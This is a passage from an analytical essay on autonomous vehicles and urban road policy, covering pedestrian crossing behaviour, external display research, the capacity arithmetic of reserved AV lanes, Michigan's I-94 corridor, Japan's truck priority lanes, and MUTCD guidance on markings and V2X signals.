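Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, argues that people now apply the jaywalking story to AVs without first examining the case. This is a reasonable complaint about the reaction to the gates, but it is less persuasive against Tranter, who identified a specific way restrictions could spread.

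### What people say they would do

Guerra, Dong and Daziano (2023), in *Pedestrians’ Perceptions of and Behavioral Responses to Driverless Cars*, tested part of the crossing game with an online survey of 1,003 people in the Philadelphia and Seattle areas. They chose these cities because pedestrians often ignore the rules in Philadelphia and have a reputation for obeying them in Seattle. They randomly assigned each person to a scenario in which none, half or all of the cars were driverless. Each person then chose 12 times between crossing mid-block and walking to the nearest signal. They varied the street's width, speed, traffic and lighting, and the length of the walk. They told people in the two groups with driverless cars that the driverless cars would stop automatically for pedestrians and might look just like ordinary cars.

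Guerra and colleagues concluded that pedestrians might worry less about jaywalking in light traffic and good visibility once driverless cars were common, but their published estimates suggest that the overall change would be small. One example is a 40-year-old woman who jaywalks less than three times a week and is at a street with two lanes in each direction, a speed of 25 miles per hour, light traffic and good visibility. The nearest signal is one and a half to two minutes away. Putting these details into the three statistical models gives her a 28 percent chance of crossing mid-block with no driverless cars, 28 percent when half the cars are driverless and 27 percent when all of them are.

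The result when half the cars were driverless fits the crossing game, since people could not tell which cars those were. The result when all the cars were driverless would not fit it if people had believed that the cars would stop, but many apparently did not. About half of those surveyed said driverless cars made them feel less safe as pedestrians, and only about 14 percent felt safer. The game depends on the risk that pedestrians perceive, which was still high for many of them.

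People who already jaywalked often may respond differently to driverless cars. With no driverless cars, those who jaywalked more than eight times a week had about 5 times the odds of crossing mid-block as those who jaywalked fewer than three times. With only driverless cars, they had about 10 times the odds. The estimates are imprecise enough that this difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, it could mean that a confident minority would exploit driverless cars while most people stayed cautious.

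Wide roads still discouraged people from crossing mid-block. Each extra lane cut the odds of doing so by 40 percent with no driverless cars and by 48 percent with only driverless cars. Guerra and colleagues recommended narrower streets and more mid-block crossings, so that people would not have to choose between a long walk and an illegal crossing, though a city could instead take the finding as a reason to keep wide roads as a barrier.

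The survey also asked what cities should do. Just over a third of people wanted to disable self-driving in places with many pedestrians, and about a quarter wanted to limit driverless cars to 30 miles per hour on urban streets. About 16 percent chose fences or other obstacles, and fewer than 15 percent chose more enforcement against jaywalking. Most people who wanted something done therefore preferred to restrict the cars. That preference would make it politically harder to fence streets for AVs, at least while people distrust them.

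Trust may grow with experience. In 2021, Pittsburgh surveyed pedestrians and cyclists about AVs, which companies were testing in the city. Bedekar (2025) reanalysed the answers in *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles*. Car owners who were extremely familiar with the technology rated AV safety at 4.0 out of 5 on average, while those who were not at all familiar with it rated it 2.8. Guerra and colleagues found a similar pattern. But people who like the technology are more likely to read about it, so neither survey shows that familiarity creates trust. Caution is also warranted with Bedekar's numbers, because the paper reports more than 1,200 respondents but its main table of safety ratings covers 787.

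The Pittsburgh respondents felt most comfortable sharing the road with AVs where there was infrastructure for both walking and cycling. This shows support for sidewalks and cycle lanes, which people can leave when they want to cross, but it is not evidence that they wanted fences.

### What happens around real cars

Researchers use "ghost driver" trials to observe what people do when a car that seems to have no driver approaches, which surveys can't show. They hide the driver, sometimes under a costume that looks like a car seat, so that pedestrians think the car is driving itself. According to Tran and colleagues, people in these trials mostly still judged a car by how it moved, for example by whether it slowed down or edged forward. That suggests many people treat an AV much like any other car, at least at first.

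In 2018 Waymo's cars routinely met pedestrians who stepped in front of them, moved away and stepped back again as a prank, according to the Los Angeles Times. The newspaper gave no figure for how often this happened, and expected it to become less common as the novelty wore off. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes similar interest in other machines, including from children who found they could play with a robot's sensors. Boredom could end these pranks, but it would not end the behaviour in Millard-Ball's model, where pedestrians cross in front of the cars to save time.

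Other drivers also take advantage of careful cars. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), passengers complained that robotaxis were too cautious and kept letting others go first. One remembered seeing a robotaxi stand still for more than 30 minutes. Another said that it "doesn't dare to compete for lanes", so other cars cut in front of it. These individual recollections can't establish how common the problem is, but they suggest that keeping pedestrians off the road would solve only part of it, because robotaxis would still have to deal with other drivers.

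Brooks, in *Unexpected Consequences of Self Driving Cars*, had predicted both problems by watching streets near his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Before stepping out, pedestrians there look for a sign that the driver has seen them. Many also wave a patient driver through when a constant stream of people is blocking a side street. Brooks worried that an AV could neither give nor understand these signals. As a result, people would stop being generous to it, and it might wait at a busy crosswalk for hours. Drivers stuck behind it would blame AVs in general. Brooks expected this to confine AVs to certain areas, such as those where people already kept to the walk signals.

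Many pedestrians don't insist on going first every time, so a car that could recognise a wave to go ahead would get through a crowd more easily without being any more dangerous. Relying on this courtesy is more promising than driving aggressively. Millard-Ball's model leaves it out, which is one reason the model may exaggerate how far pedestrians would bring traffic to a halt.

### Telling pedestrians what a car will do

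Engineers have tried to replace the driver's nod with external displays, which use lights, text, symbols or sounds to tell people outside what an AV is doing. Drive.AI's test vans in Texas, for example, could show "Waiting for you to cross" on a screen.

Tran and colleagues reviewed 620 publications on these displays from 2014 to 2025 to find out whether the research was converging. They found agreement on the basics. A display should be simple and visual, and should describe what the car is doing without telling people what to do. Drive.AI's message shows why, because two people waiting may each think it applies to them, and the van stopping doesn't guarantee that a car in the next lane will stop too.

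Researchers still disagree about whether AVs need displays. Supporters say that displays can make up for lost eye contact and clear up doubt when a car slows for no obvious reason. Critics reply that people already rely on a car's movement, and that a display may distract them or make them too confident. Virtual-reality experiments tend to find clear benefits, while trials with physical vehicles give more mixed results. Only ten of the papers dealt with AVs already in service or being tested on real roads.

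In a virtual-reality experiment reported in *eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026), forty people took turns as a pedestrian, a cyclist and a driver, and met AVs with and without a light band that pulsed when the car was going to yield. In all three roles, they felt safer, trusted the AVs more and found the situation less demanding with the light band. This supports using one kind of signal for everybody. But the experiment tested only encounters in which the AV yielded, so it can't show whether people would wait when a car was not going to stop. In the pedestrian's scene, human-driven cars in the far lane never stopped, so feeling safe could be dangerous there. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) used eye tracking in virtual reality to study how displays interfere with crossing this kind of multi-lane street.

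Companies have mostly chosen simpler signals than researchers have imagined. In 2020 Waymo put lighted domes on the roofs of its cars to help passengers find them, and by 2023 the domes could also show a symbol warning that a pedestrian was crossing. Tran and colleagues found that in China, Baidu and Pony.ai relied mainly on their cars' movement as a signal. If AVs can operate without special displays, a city has little reason to think that pedestrians need displays to understand them, or need to be fenced off because they can't tell what the cars will do.

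Where the problem is that pedestrians do not know what an AV will do, displays weaken the case for separation, because people can cross more safely when they know that a car is stopping. Displays do much less to prevent pedestrians from holding up traffic. An AV could display a message that it would not stop, but people who knew that it would brake for them anyway could ignore it.

Some signals may even encourage people to step out in front of AVs. Singapore requires AVs to show distinctive lights when they are driving themselves, and China has drafted a standard for similar lamps. In the earlier example, if half the cars were AVs and all cars looked alike, crossing in front of a random car would be worth about −4, so people would wait. If every AV had a lamp, pedestrians could tell which cars were AVs, and crossing in front of one would be worth 0.9, so they would cross. Brooks reported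 that at least one manufacturer was making its self-driving test cars look ordinary so that other drivers would not bully them. The lamps help police and anyone who wants to avoid AVs, but they would also let pedestrians exploit AVs long before most traffic was automated.

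## Lanes reserved for autonomous vehicles, 2017 to 2026

A dedicated lane is open only to AVs, while a priority lane favours them without excluding other vehicles. The automated highways of the 1990s depended on dedicated lanes for most of their extra capacity. Today's AVs drive among other cars, so a highway department can weigh the benefits of a reserved lane against its drawbacks.

The lane might carry more vehicles, because AVs can follow one another closely without human drivers between them. It would also be easier for a computer to drive in. *Automated Vehicles and Infrastructure Enablers* (Coyner and Bittner, 2025), a report for the engineering society SAE, describes it as simpler than a road that AVs share with human drivers, pedestrians and bicycles. If traffic in the lane moves faster than in the lanes beside it, more people may buy AVs. But where a highway has no room for an extra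 lane, the department has to take an existing one away from other drivers.

### How many AVs a reserved lane needs

A hypothetical highway has three full lanes in one direction. If an AV following another AV keeps a headway of 0.9 seconds, and all other vehicles keep 1.8 seconds, a lane carries 4,000 vehicles an hour when they are all AVs and 2,000 when none are.

If AVs make up a share p of the traffic and mix with it at random, the chance that a vehicle and the one in front are both AVs is p². Each such pair saves 0.9 seconds, so the average headway is 1.8 − 0.9p². Three lanes provide 3 × 3,600 = 10,800 seconds of lane time every hour, and the road carries:

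vehicles per hour = 10,800 / (1.8 − 0.9p²)

Now suppose the department reserves one lane and makes all AVs use it. That lane can take 4,000 AVs an hour, and the other two lanes can take 4,000 ordinary vehicles between them. If the mix of arriving vehicles stays the same, whichever part fills first limits the whole road, which carries the smaller of:

4,000 / (1 − p) and 4,000 / p

| Share of AVs | Three mixed lanes | One lane reserved |
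|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,030 | 4,440 |
| 20% | 6,120 | 5,000 |
| 38% | 6,470 | 6,450 |
| 50% | 6,860 | 8,000 |
| 56% | 7,120 | 7,140 |
| 70% | 7,950 | 5,710 |

Reserving the lane for AVs increases capacity only when they make up between about 38 and 56 percent of traffic. Below that range, the AV lane has unused capacity while ordinary vehicles queue. Above it, AVs queue while the ordinary lanes are half empty. The largest gain is 17 percent, when half the vehicles are AVs. When 20 percent are AVs, reserving the lane reduces capacity by 18 percent.

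These limits depend heavily on the assumptions. On a road with four lanes in each direction, the range is 28 to 45 percent, and with two lanes it is 59 to 73 percent, because one lane is then half the road. If AVs could also use the ordinary lanes, the upper limit would disappear. In that case, with 70 percent AVs, the three-lane road would carry about 8,400 vehicles an hour, more than it would with all lanes mixed. If cautious AVs kept the same 1.8-second headway as other vehicles, a reserved lane would never increase capacity.

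Joining the lane would also be difficult, because at 65 miles per hour a headway of 0.9 seconds leaves only about 70 feet between cars. Allowing for this with the one-quarter cut that PATH made for platoons would lower the reserved lane's capacity to 3,000 vehicles an hour and narrow the range to between 38 and 45 percent.

Published research supports the lower limit in general terms. Coyner and Bittner report that simulations and economic analysis do not justify widespread dedicated lanes until AVs are much more common. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews models published since 2017 and likewise finds that such lanes tend to be worthwhile only as the share of AVs rises. A single national threshold would be misleading, because the lower limit in the example ranges from 28 to 59 percent depending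 only on the number of lanes.

### An incentive that wears off

Total capacity does not measure how delays are divided between AVs and other vehicles. Suppose 6,000 vehicles an hour arrive at the three-lane road and a fifth of them are AVs. Three mixed lanes can carry them all. With one lane reserved, the 1,200 AVs fit easily in it, but the other 4,800 vehicles must use two lanes that can carry only 4,000. After an hour, 800 of them are queuing, and the last to arrive will be delayed by 12 minutes.

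That delay is a large part of the incentive to buy an AV. The lane benefits AV passengers mainly by letting them avoid a queue that it helped create. A department that reserves a lane early therefore speeds up adoption by delaying other drivers.

Yu, Shepherd and Gao (2026), in *Dedicated Autonomous Vehicle Lane Measure for Development of Autonomous Vehicles*, modelled how a dedicated AV lane might affect traffic in Yizhuang, a part of Beijing with an official zone for demonstrating AVs. In their model, the lane, congestion and people's choice of vehicle can affect one another over time. In their scenarios, the dedicated lane raised the AVs' market share significantly, but as more people switched, the lane filled up and its speed advantage shrank. Eventually the AV lane was overcrowded and the ordinary lanes were underused, the reverse of how they began.

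In the three-lane example, too, ordinary vehicles queue at first and AVs queue later. The lane starts the kind of self-reinforcing process that produces path dependence, because it encourages people to buy AVs, and more AVs make the lane easier to justify. Congestion then weakens this process. It is uncertain how strong the first stage would be in practice, because the result comes from modelled commuters rather than people who had bought cars.

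Yu and colleagues also examined a flexible lane, which could ease the conflict between promoting AVs and keeping other traffic moving. In the three-lane example, a flexible rule might leave the lane open to everyone until about 38 percent of vehicles were AVs, then reserve it for AVs, and let them use the other lanes too once it was full. This would avoid the initial loss of capacity but also remove the early incentive to buy an AV.

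### How people drive beside an AV lane

Models of dedicated lanes rely on assumptions about how human drivers will behave next to them. Chen and colleagues tested this behaviour near motorway ramps, where vehicles entering or leaving an AV lane may cross the paths of vehicles joining or leaving the motorway. In late 2025, they assigned each of 63 licensed drivers to one of four layouts on a three-lane motorway in a virtual-reality simulator.

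The motorway had three 1.5 km stretches, each running from an entry ramp to an exit ramp. In the first of four layouts, the AV lane ran the full length of each stretch. In the second, it started 150 metres before the entry ramp and ended 150 metres after the exit ramp. In the third, it started 150 metres after the entry ramp and ended 150 metres before the exit ramp. The fourth layout had no AV lane. Every driver completed four drives of about eight minutes, in which each new vehicle in the surrounding traffic had a 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent chance of being an automated truck.

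The layout had no detectable effect on how closely drivers followed other vehicles and made little difference to travel time. Average times to cover a 1.5 km stretch ranged from 57.8 to 59.4 seconds across the layouts.

The share of trucks did affect how closely people followed. With 20 percent trucks, drivers spent 28.5 percent of their following time less than 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle in front. With 80 percent trucks, this fell to 18.1 percent. Drivers kept longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars, and they spent more of their time behind trucks as trucks became more common. Their gaps behind each type of vehicle did not change, so they had not become more careful around automation. Chen and colleagues warn that people might behave differently on a real road, since earlier field studies found drivers following vans and light trucks more closely than cars.

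The finding on layout is weaker than it sounds because the study had only 63 drivers, enough to detect only a large effect. Chen and colleagues had calculated that they needed 116 to detect a medium-sized one. Near-collisions with the vehicle ahead ranged from 1.5 per 100 km with the longest AV lane to 4.9 with the lane that matched the ramps exactly, compared with 3.2 with no AV lane. These differences could be due to chance, but they are large enough to justify a bigger study before anyone concludes that the position of the entrances doesn't matter.

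The experiment also provides little evidence about the harm of losing a lane, which would appear in congested traffic. Traffic in the ramp sections averaged about 93 km/h, and the following behaviour that the researchers analysed included no stop-and-go driving. The automated trucks did not offer the capacity that supporters hope for either. Their target headway in the AV lane was three seconds, which would let a lane carry only about 1,200 trucks an hour.

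### Interstate 94 in Michigan

The most ambitious plan in the United States is for Interstate 94 between Ann Arbor and Detroit. In August 2020 the Michigan Department of Transportation chose a private company, Cavnue, to develop it. The launch announcement, carried by Michigan Business Network, described a "driverless vehicle corridor" more than 40 miles long and listed Ford, GM, Toyota and Waymo among the project's advisers.

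Cavnue paid for a three-mile pilot on the westbound side, between Belleville and Rawsonville roads. Workers separated the left lane from the middle lane with flexible posts and put up poles with radar, sensors and radios in the median. The lane was ready in May 2024. According to Michigan Public (2024), it was open to all vehicles except semi-trucks. Cavnue tested vehicles there outside peak hours, and MDOT (2024) planned to leave the lane open to the public at all other times.

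The pilot therefore took very little from ordinary drivers, but it was hardly a lane for autonomous vehicles. Michigan Public describes it as communicating with cars that have adaptive cruise control and lane assistance, which still need a driver. MDOT says it wants to support "connected and automated" vehicles, and that many cars already have some connection or automation.

The full plan covers 39 miles in both directions. MDOT's *Frequently asked questions* says that all vehicles except trucks could use the left lane at first, entering and leaving through openings at least 2,000 feet long, or about 21 seconds of driving at 65 miles per hour. Once enough connected and automated vehicles were using the lane, MDOT might close it to everyone else. MDOT has not set that threshold, which will depend on studies of traffic and revenue.

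The definition of an automated vehicle could matter more than the threshold MDOT picks. Cavnue expects half of all cars to have some automation by the early 2030s, according to Axios' *First look* (2024). If MDOT counted all of those, the share would fall inside the range where a reserved lane increases capacity in the three-lane example. But that gain comes from AVs that can safely follow each other at 0.9 seconds, which a car with lane assistance and an inattentive driver cannot do. MDOT could therefore close the lane to other drivers years before doing so would increase capacity. A threshold based partly on revenue could add to this risk, because the lane might pay for itself before it improved traffic.

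Besides the capacity argument, Michele Mueller, who oversees MDOT's work on automated driving, argued that the lane project would improve safety and reduce congestion because automated cars react faster than people. Epperson, in *MDOT seeks feedback about pilot program for self-driving cars*, adds that research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety casts doubt on this claim for cars that are connected but not automated. Fast reactions are also useful in any lane, not only a reserved one. Cavnue cites a European study in which traffic jams without an obvious cause became shorter even when only one car in 100 responded to guidance from the road. If that is right, much of the benefit is available without excluding any drivers from the lane.

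MDOT looked for ways to avoid taking an existing lane. *I-94 Connected and Automated Vehicle Corridor*, MDOT's online guide to the plan, says there was too little land to add a lane in each direction, and in places too little to use the shoulder. Using the right lane would have conflicted with the ramps, so the existing left lane was the remaining option.

Cavnue estimates that westbound I-94 carries about 100,000 vehicles a day, or about 33,000 per lane if they are spread evenly over three lanes. If MDOT reserved one lane when only 5 percent of vehicles qualified, each of the other two would have to carry 47,500. This is a good reason to open the lane to everyone at first and to be cautious about when to restrict it.

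Federal officials completed their environmental review of the 39 miles on April 25, 2025, according to the permitting record *I-94 CAV-C*. They found that the project would have no significant impact. In a May announcement, Cavnue (2025) described the decision as clearing the whole corridor and mentioned a planned 50-year agreement to develop and operate it.

On May 21 the commissioners of Washtenaw County, which includes Ann Arbor, voted unanimously to oppose the I-94 corridor and any toll lanes on highways in the county. They were concerned that fees would fall hardest on poorer residents (Transport Topics, *Michigan County Board Opposes I-94 Self-Driving Corridor*). Commissioner Yousef Rabhi objected to giving up a lane for a "bougie, out-of-touch technology" (Meerschaert, 2025, *Washtenaw County Commissioners oppose I-94 CAV project*). He had already complained to WEMU (2024) that a company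 would profit from "public infrastructure that we the people own".

MDOT replied that it had consulted the public extensively and had no record of the county objecting during the comment period. It also said that any fee would be optional and would need state and federal approval. But if the I-94 lane became exclusive, drivers who did not pay would have one lane fewer than before. This makes an optional fee a weaker answer to critics than it would be if the money paid for a new lane.

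MDOT's *I-94 Connected and Automated Vehicle (CAV) Corridor Project* gives December 2025 as the expected end of the pilot. Cavnue (2024) had described a two-year test starting in July 2024, which would have ended in mid-2026. Cavnue's project page still calls the 39 miles a "future" corridor, and neither organisation's page reports that construction of the longer lane has begun. After federal approval, the project still needed a final agreement and a decision about fees.

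Cavnue, now owned by the engineering firm Consor, has meanwhile won work that does not require a reserved lane. In Texas, it has equipped more than four miles of State Highway 130 with cameras and other sensors. The state's transportation department, TxDOT, uses them to spot hazards and warn drivers. Consor Engineers' *Cavnue Awarded Contract to Deliver Next Generation Traffic Operations Data Service* (2026) describes a similar service for Interstate 95 in Virginia. Tennessee's transportation department chose the company for a pilot freight corridor on Interstate 40 (TDOT, 2026).

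Information is easier to sell than an exclusive lane, because it can help ordinary drivers from the first day. In the Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *A Lifetime on the Move*, Cavnue co-founder Tyler Duvall said that the driverless-truck companies Aurora and Kodiak were not building businesses that depended on Cavnue's roads, and that he did not want them to.

### Trucks on the Shin-Tomei Expressway

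Japan began with a more limited restriction. On March 3, 2025, the government started trials on the Shin-Tomei Expressway between the Suruga Bay Numazu and Hamamatsu service areas. From 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. on weekdays, the first lane became a priority lane for self-driving trucks. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Start of Demonstrations for Self-driving Trucks on the New Tomei Expressway* (2025) lists three other features to be tested there. Trucks would park and set off automatically, receive warnings of roadworks beyond the range of their sensors, and get help from roadside equipment when merging.

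The priority lane operates for 35 hours a week, about a fifth of the time, at hours when fewer people are likely to want it. It also serves trucks, the vehicles with the clearest commercial need for automation. Japan is short of truck drivers, and a long overnight trip between cities gives a company more hours of driving to automate than a commute does. On I-94, by contrast, MDOT plans to keep trucks in the right lane, although it lists freight on its project page among the uses it hopes to support eventually.

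In one trial on the Shin-Tomei Expressway, from February 16 to 20, 2026, a semi-trailer carried customers' parcels on two round trips between Tokyo and Osaka, about 500 km each way. Logistics Manager reports that the truck used automated driving for about 100 km of the journey, between two service areas. The system was "Level 2+", which means a driver still had to supervise it. One driver said it took some time to learn but was reassuring after that.

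This shows that a supervised truck could handle the stretch with real freight on board. It is not evidence that the priority lane helped, since the report does not mention the lane or compare the truck's performance with and without it. To find out, the ministries would need to compare how often trucks brake hard, or hand control back to the driver, on nights with and without the priority lane.

Japan also plans separate roads for automated freight, called autoflow roads. According to The Japan Times, the transport ministry wants to build them in the medians of some expressways between Tokyo and Osaka, or under those expressways, and to open them in the mid-2030s. Automated vehicles would carry goods day and night at 70 to 80 km/h. The ministry scheduled tests on its own track from November 2025 to February 2026 to find a suitable road width and check safety. It plans more tests by fiscal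 2027 on an unopened section of the Shin-Tomei Expressway.

The ministry forecasts that Japan will be unable to transport some 940 million tons of freight in fiscal 2030. It expects the new roads to carry 8 to 22 percent of that, or roughly 75 to 207 million tons. The shortage is expected several years before the roads open, so trucks on existing expressways will have to meet most of the early need. If driverless trucks can do this, they will weaken the case for building separate roads.

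Coyner and Bittner include case studies from the European Union, Britain, the Near East, Singapore, Canada and Japan. They note that some other countries plan wider use of dedicated lanes than the United States does. American states and cities have so far concentrated on limited uses.

### Giving a lane back

How hard it is to undo a reserved lane depends on how it is separated from other traffic. Japan's priority lane returns to general use every morning at five. Signs helped the Michigan pilot switch between testing and ordinary traffic. Removing the flexible posts would take more work, but far less than moving a curb. An autoflow road under an expressway would be the hardest to undo, because a tunnel just wide enough for freight vehicles would have few other uses.

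Contracts could lock in the lane more strongly than posts. If Michigan signed a 50-year agreement and Cavnue came to rely on fees from the lane, a later government that wanted to open it to everybody might have to compensate the company. Britain's railways faced a similar problem with the owners of small coal wagons, whose rights outlasted the wagons' usefulness. Michigan could avoid much of this problem by stating in advance when the lane would revert and what the company would receive.

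Buses are the most obvious alternative use for a reserved lane. MDOT already intends to let public buses use the I-94 lane for free, and sees this as a way to make bus services faster and more reliable. In the three-lane example, when 20 percent of vehicles are AVs and the ordinary lanes are full, the reserved lane carries 1,000 AVs an hour. If each AV carries one person, 25 buses with 40 passengers each would carry as many people. The lane has room for both, so an AV lane that opens too early could still be worthwhile as a bus lane, though it would be harder to justify with few buses to use it.

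MDOT is also considering bus lanes on Washtenaw Avenue and Huron Street in Ann Arbor. More than 230 people commented on the plans, and on each of two sections about nine in ten favoured a bus-lane design at least to some extent. By July 2026 MDOT was pursuing those designs, without widening the road. The commenters were not a random sample, but their responses suggest that residents of the county that opposed the I-94 plan do not object to every reserved lane. Unlike a bus lane, which serves anyone who can pay the fare, an exclusive AV lane would at first serve mainly people who could afford a new car.

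Washtenaw Avenue also differs from the AV projects in that people walk along and across it. The lanes in Michigan and Japan are on highways that already exclude pedestrians, so they separate vehicles only from other vehicles. On a city street, someone walking at 3.5 feet per second needs 3.4 seconds to cross a 12-foot lane. If AVs filled that lane at 0.9-second headways, no gap would be long enough. A signal that stopped them for half of each cycle would let people cross but cut the lane's capacity from 4,000 vehicles an hour to 2,000. To keep the full 4,000, a city would have to send pedestrians over or under the road.

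## Road markings, signals and roadside equipment for machine drivers, 2016 to 2026

A highway department can make a road easier for computers to interpret with wider lines, steadier signals or radio messages. Unlike a reserved lane, these changes don't affect who may use part of the road. Few residents will campaign against them, so they could spread much further than AV lanes before anyone objects.

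### How a computer reads a road

Cameras can detect colours, text and painted lines, but they need enough light and contrast. Radar measures the distance and speed of objects and works in fog and heavy rain, but it can't detect paint. Lidar, the kind of laser scanner that Google's early cars used, measures shapes in three dimensions and can detect a line that reflects more light than the pavement does. Many systems also use a stored map to predict where a line or a traffic light should be.

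According to TxDOT's *Traffic Control Device Considerations for Automated Vehicles* (2025), part of the Texas edition of the MUTCD, driving systems have a "limited ability to interpolate across gaps" in signs and markings. A human driver can usually guess where a worn line is from the curb and the other cars.

Work zones often have too many lines. When a crew shifts a lane, the old line may stay visible beside the new one, or leave a scar where workers ground it off. A driving system that follows the old line or the scar can put the car in the wrong place. Caltrans' *Provisions for Traffic Control Devices* (2026), from California's edition of the manual, describes this as a particular concern.

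LED signals can flicker too fast for people to notice. Suppose a lamp switches on and off 100 times a second and is dark for half of each cycle, or 5 milliseconds. If a camera takes 1-millisecond exposures at random moments, about 40 percent of them will show the lamp completely dark. The software then has to work out whether the signal is broken, hidden or working normally.

Inconsistent signal placement, such as overhead lights at one junction and lights on a roadside post at the next, makes it harder for an automated driving system to identify which light applies to its lane. Signs vary too, and *Traffic Sign Characteristics for Machine Vision Safety Benefits* (2024) lists differences in shape, size, content, installation and reflectivity among those used by American agencies.

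All of these problems affect a robotaxi with lidar and a detailed map less than they affect a family car with one camera behind the windshield.

### What the manual recommends

The 11th edition of the MUTCD, from December 2023, gave automated vehicles their own chapter, Part 5, which had previously covered roads with little traffic. MD CAV Working Group's *Introduction to Part 5 Traffic Control Device Considerations for Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes it as the first American regulatory standard with guidance on preparing roads for these vehicles. California's version, dated January 18, 2026, includes this advice:

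| | What Caltrans recommends considering |
|---|---|
| Lane and edge lines | Lines at least 6 inches wide, evenly spaced dashes, and extra contrast on pale pavement |
| Ramps | Dotted lines that continue the road's edge across the opening, and chevrons in the wedge beside an exit |
| Signals | The same mounting position and number of lights along a road, reflective borders, and attention to how fast LEDs refresh |
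| Work zones | Unbroken lines where lanes shift, and prompt removal of old ones |

The wording is weak. Agencies "seeking to better accommodate" driving systems "should consider" these measures, so an agency without that aim can ignore them. TxDOT adds that no one has to use Part 5's provisions. States had until January 18, 2026 to adopt the new edition, but according to NCUTCD (2026), a federal official told the manual's advisory committee that late states were unlikely to face financial penalties.

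The one mandatory rule in California's chapter is that machine-readable codes on signs must be invisible to people and must not make the sign harder to read. This protects human drivers from clutter, but passers-by cannot check whether the hidden code matches the visible sign. An agency that used such codes would need a way to inspect both.

Caltrans says most of its advice could also help human drivers. Geometry supports this for line width, since a 6-inch line looks as wide from 150 feet away as a 4-inch line does from 100 feet, to a camera or an eye. A car travelling at 65 miles per hour covers the extra 50 feet in about half a second. The claim is weaker for raised markers, which Caltrans recommends only as a supplement to paint. California had long marked lanes with small ceramic domes that drivers could feel through their tyres, but in 2017 the state decided to phase them out, partly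 because of automated vehicles.

Researchers have used cameras to test road markings. Roads & Bridges' *A clear line of sight* describes NCHRP 20-102(6), a national project on markings for machine vision, at a Texas A&M University test site. The university also hosted the closed-course test in MnDOT's *Pavement markings to support automated vehicles* (2025), which compared lines 4 and 6 inches wide. Each dash was 10 feet long, followed by a gap of 30 or 40 feet. The longer gap reduces the painted share of the line from 25 percent to 20, and a car traveling at 65 miles per hour reaches a new dash every 0.52 seconds instead of every 0.42. Such a test can measure how well a camera tracks a line, but not how many crashes a better line would prevent.

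An Australian analysis came closer to answering that question. Austroads' *Road marking practice to support new and future vehicles* reports that better lane and edge lines would bring safety benefits worth 3.28 times their cost. Even if the benefits were only a third of that, they would roughly cover the cost.

The main beneficiaries of better road markings may be ordinary cars with lane-keeping, rather than cars that do all the driving. The manual's definition of an AV includes any vehicle that controls its own steering, speed or braking for part of the time. Millions of cars with lane-keeping meet that definition, which gives agencies a reason to improve their lines even if robotaxis never need them.

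### Do sensors favour separate cycle lanes?

Part 5's only advice on cycling is to use signs to warn drivers where a bicycle lane ends or merges. It also notes that sensors can more easily detect bicycle facilities separated from motor traffic by vertical objects or a change of level. This makes sense because a post or curb, unlike a painted line, gives radar or lidar something solid to detect.

That gives agencies one more argument for segregation, though a small one. The passage is an observation rather than a recommendation, and many cyclists want protected lanes anyway. The argument would be more worrying if a city used it to keep cyclists off roads that lack such lanes, as British cycling clubs feared in the 1930s. It also doesn't apply at junctions, where posts usually stop and turning cars cross the cyclists' path, so a car isn't ready for city streets until it can detect cyclists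 reliably there too.

California's chapter has separate sections on signs, markings, signals, work zones, rail crossings and bicycles, but none on pedestrians. It therefore contains no recommendation that cities restrict walking and no advice on making crosswalks easier for a computer to recognise.

### Who writes the next version

Part 5 of the manual will probably grow. Wisconsin's transportation department told its engineers that the manual's advisory committee and the Federal Highway Administration were working with vehicle manufacturers to expand it. In June 2026 the committee approved an item on changes to Part 5 that researchers had recommended in an appendix to a national report, NCHRP 1140 (Boudreau (2026), in *Chair's Message*).

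The committee's approval does not change the manual. The federal agency's first revision, in March 2026, only corrected errors. The agency is working on a more substantial revision, which will need formal public comment.

This process could give manufacturers the kind of influence motordom had over the model traffic ordinance. But pedestrians and cyclists are better represented now. According to Boudreau, the same committee has a technical committee on bicycles and a task force on pedestrians, which is trying to clearly distinguish walkers from people on electric scooters and similar devices.

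### A turquoise lamp and a white light

Some equipment exists only because of AVs, such as the turquoise lamps that Mercedes-Benz received permission to use in California and Nevada in December 2023. The lamps show when a car is driving itself, so a police officer who sees one has less reason to stop a driver for looking away from the road. Turquoise is easy to distinguish from the red, amber and blue lights already on the road. Another unused colour might have worked as well, so adopting turquoise as the standard would be harmless, like adopting the octagonal stop sign. But a lamp of any colour that identifies AVs makes them easier for pedestrians to exploit.

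Ali Hajbabaie and colleagues at North Carolina State University have proposed a fourth colour for traffic signals. When enough AVs are approaching a junction, they agree by radio on the order in which to cross, and the signal turns white. Human drivers then follow the vehicle in front, stopping if it stops. When too few AVs are present, the signal returns to red, yellow and green.

In the group's simulations, the white phase cut delay by 3 percent when 10 percent of vehicles were AVs and by 10.7 percent when 30 percent were. A driver who would otherwise wait 30 seconds would save about 1 second in the first case and 3 seconds in the second. A city would have to teach every driver a new signal, and few would notice the gain at first.

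The early simulations left out pedestrians. The group later added them and found that pedestrians' waits could fall too. This depends on the city giving them a clear signal of their own, because someone at the curb can't use the instruction to "follow the car in front". It also depends on how much weight the program gives their time. A program that minimises delay per vehicle, rather than per person, could hold 20 people at the curb to let one car through.

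### Signals that use radio

V2X means radio messages between vehicles and signals, roadside equipment, other vehicles or people. A traffic light with V2X can transmit its colour and the time until it changes, whereas a camera can detect only the colour, and a truck can block its view. Caltrans describes radio as a complement to the car's own sensors for signals, work zones and approaching trains.

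Like the automated highway, V2X is of little use until both roads and vehicles are equipped, so neither side has much reason to go first, but public money can pay for the first transmitters. AASHTO Journal's *FHWA Issues $96.5M in Advanced Technology Grants* lists $5.6 million for California to expand its V2X equipment and $5.2 million for Maine to build a statewide hazard warning system.

Early adopters also risk choosing the wrong technology. American agencies spent years installing a Wi-Fi-like radio system called DSRC. In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission decided to give much of DSRC's radio band to ordinary Wi-Fi and the rest to a rival system based on mobile phone technology. So few cars had matching radios that regulators could abandon DSRC despite the equipment already installed.

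Phones can also take part in V2X, so a pedestrian's phone could warn a car that someone is about to step out from behind a van. This would be valuable as an additional safeguard, but if carmakers came to rely on it, a child without a phone would be in more danger than an adult with one.

### Junctions without lanes or lights

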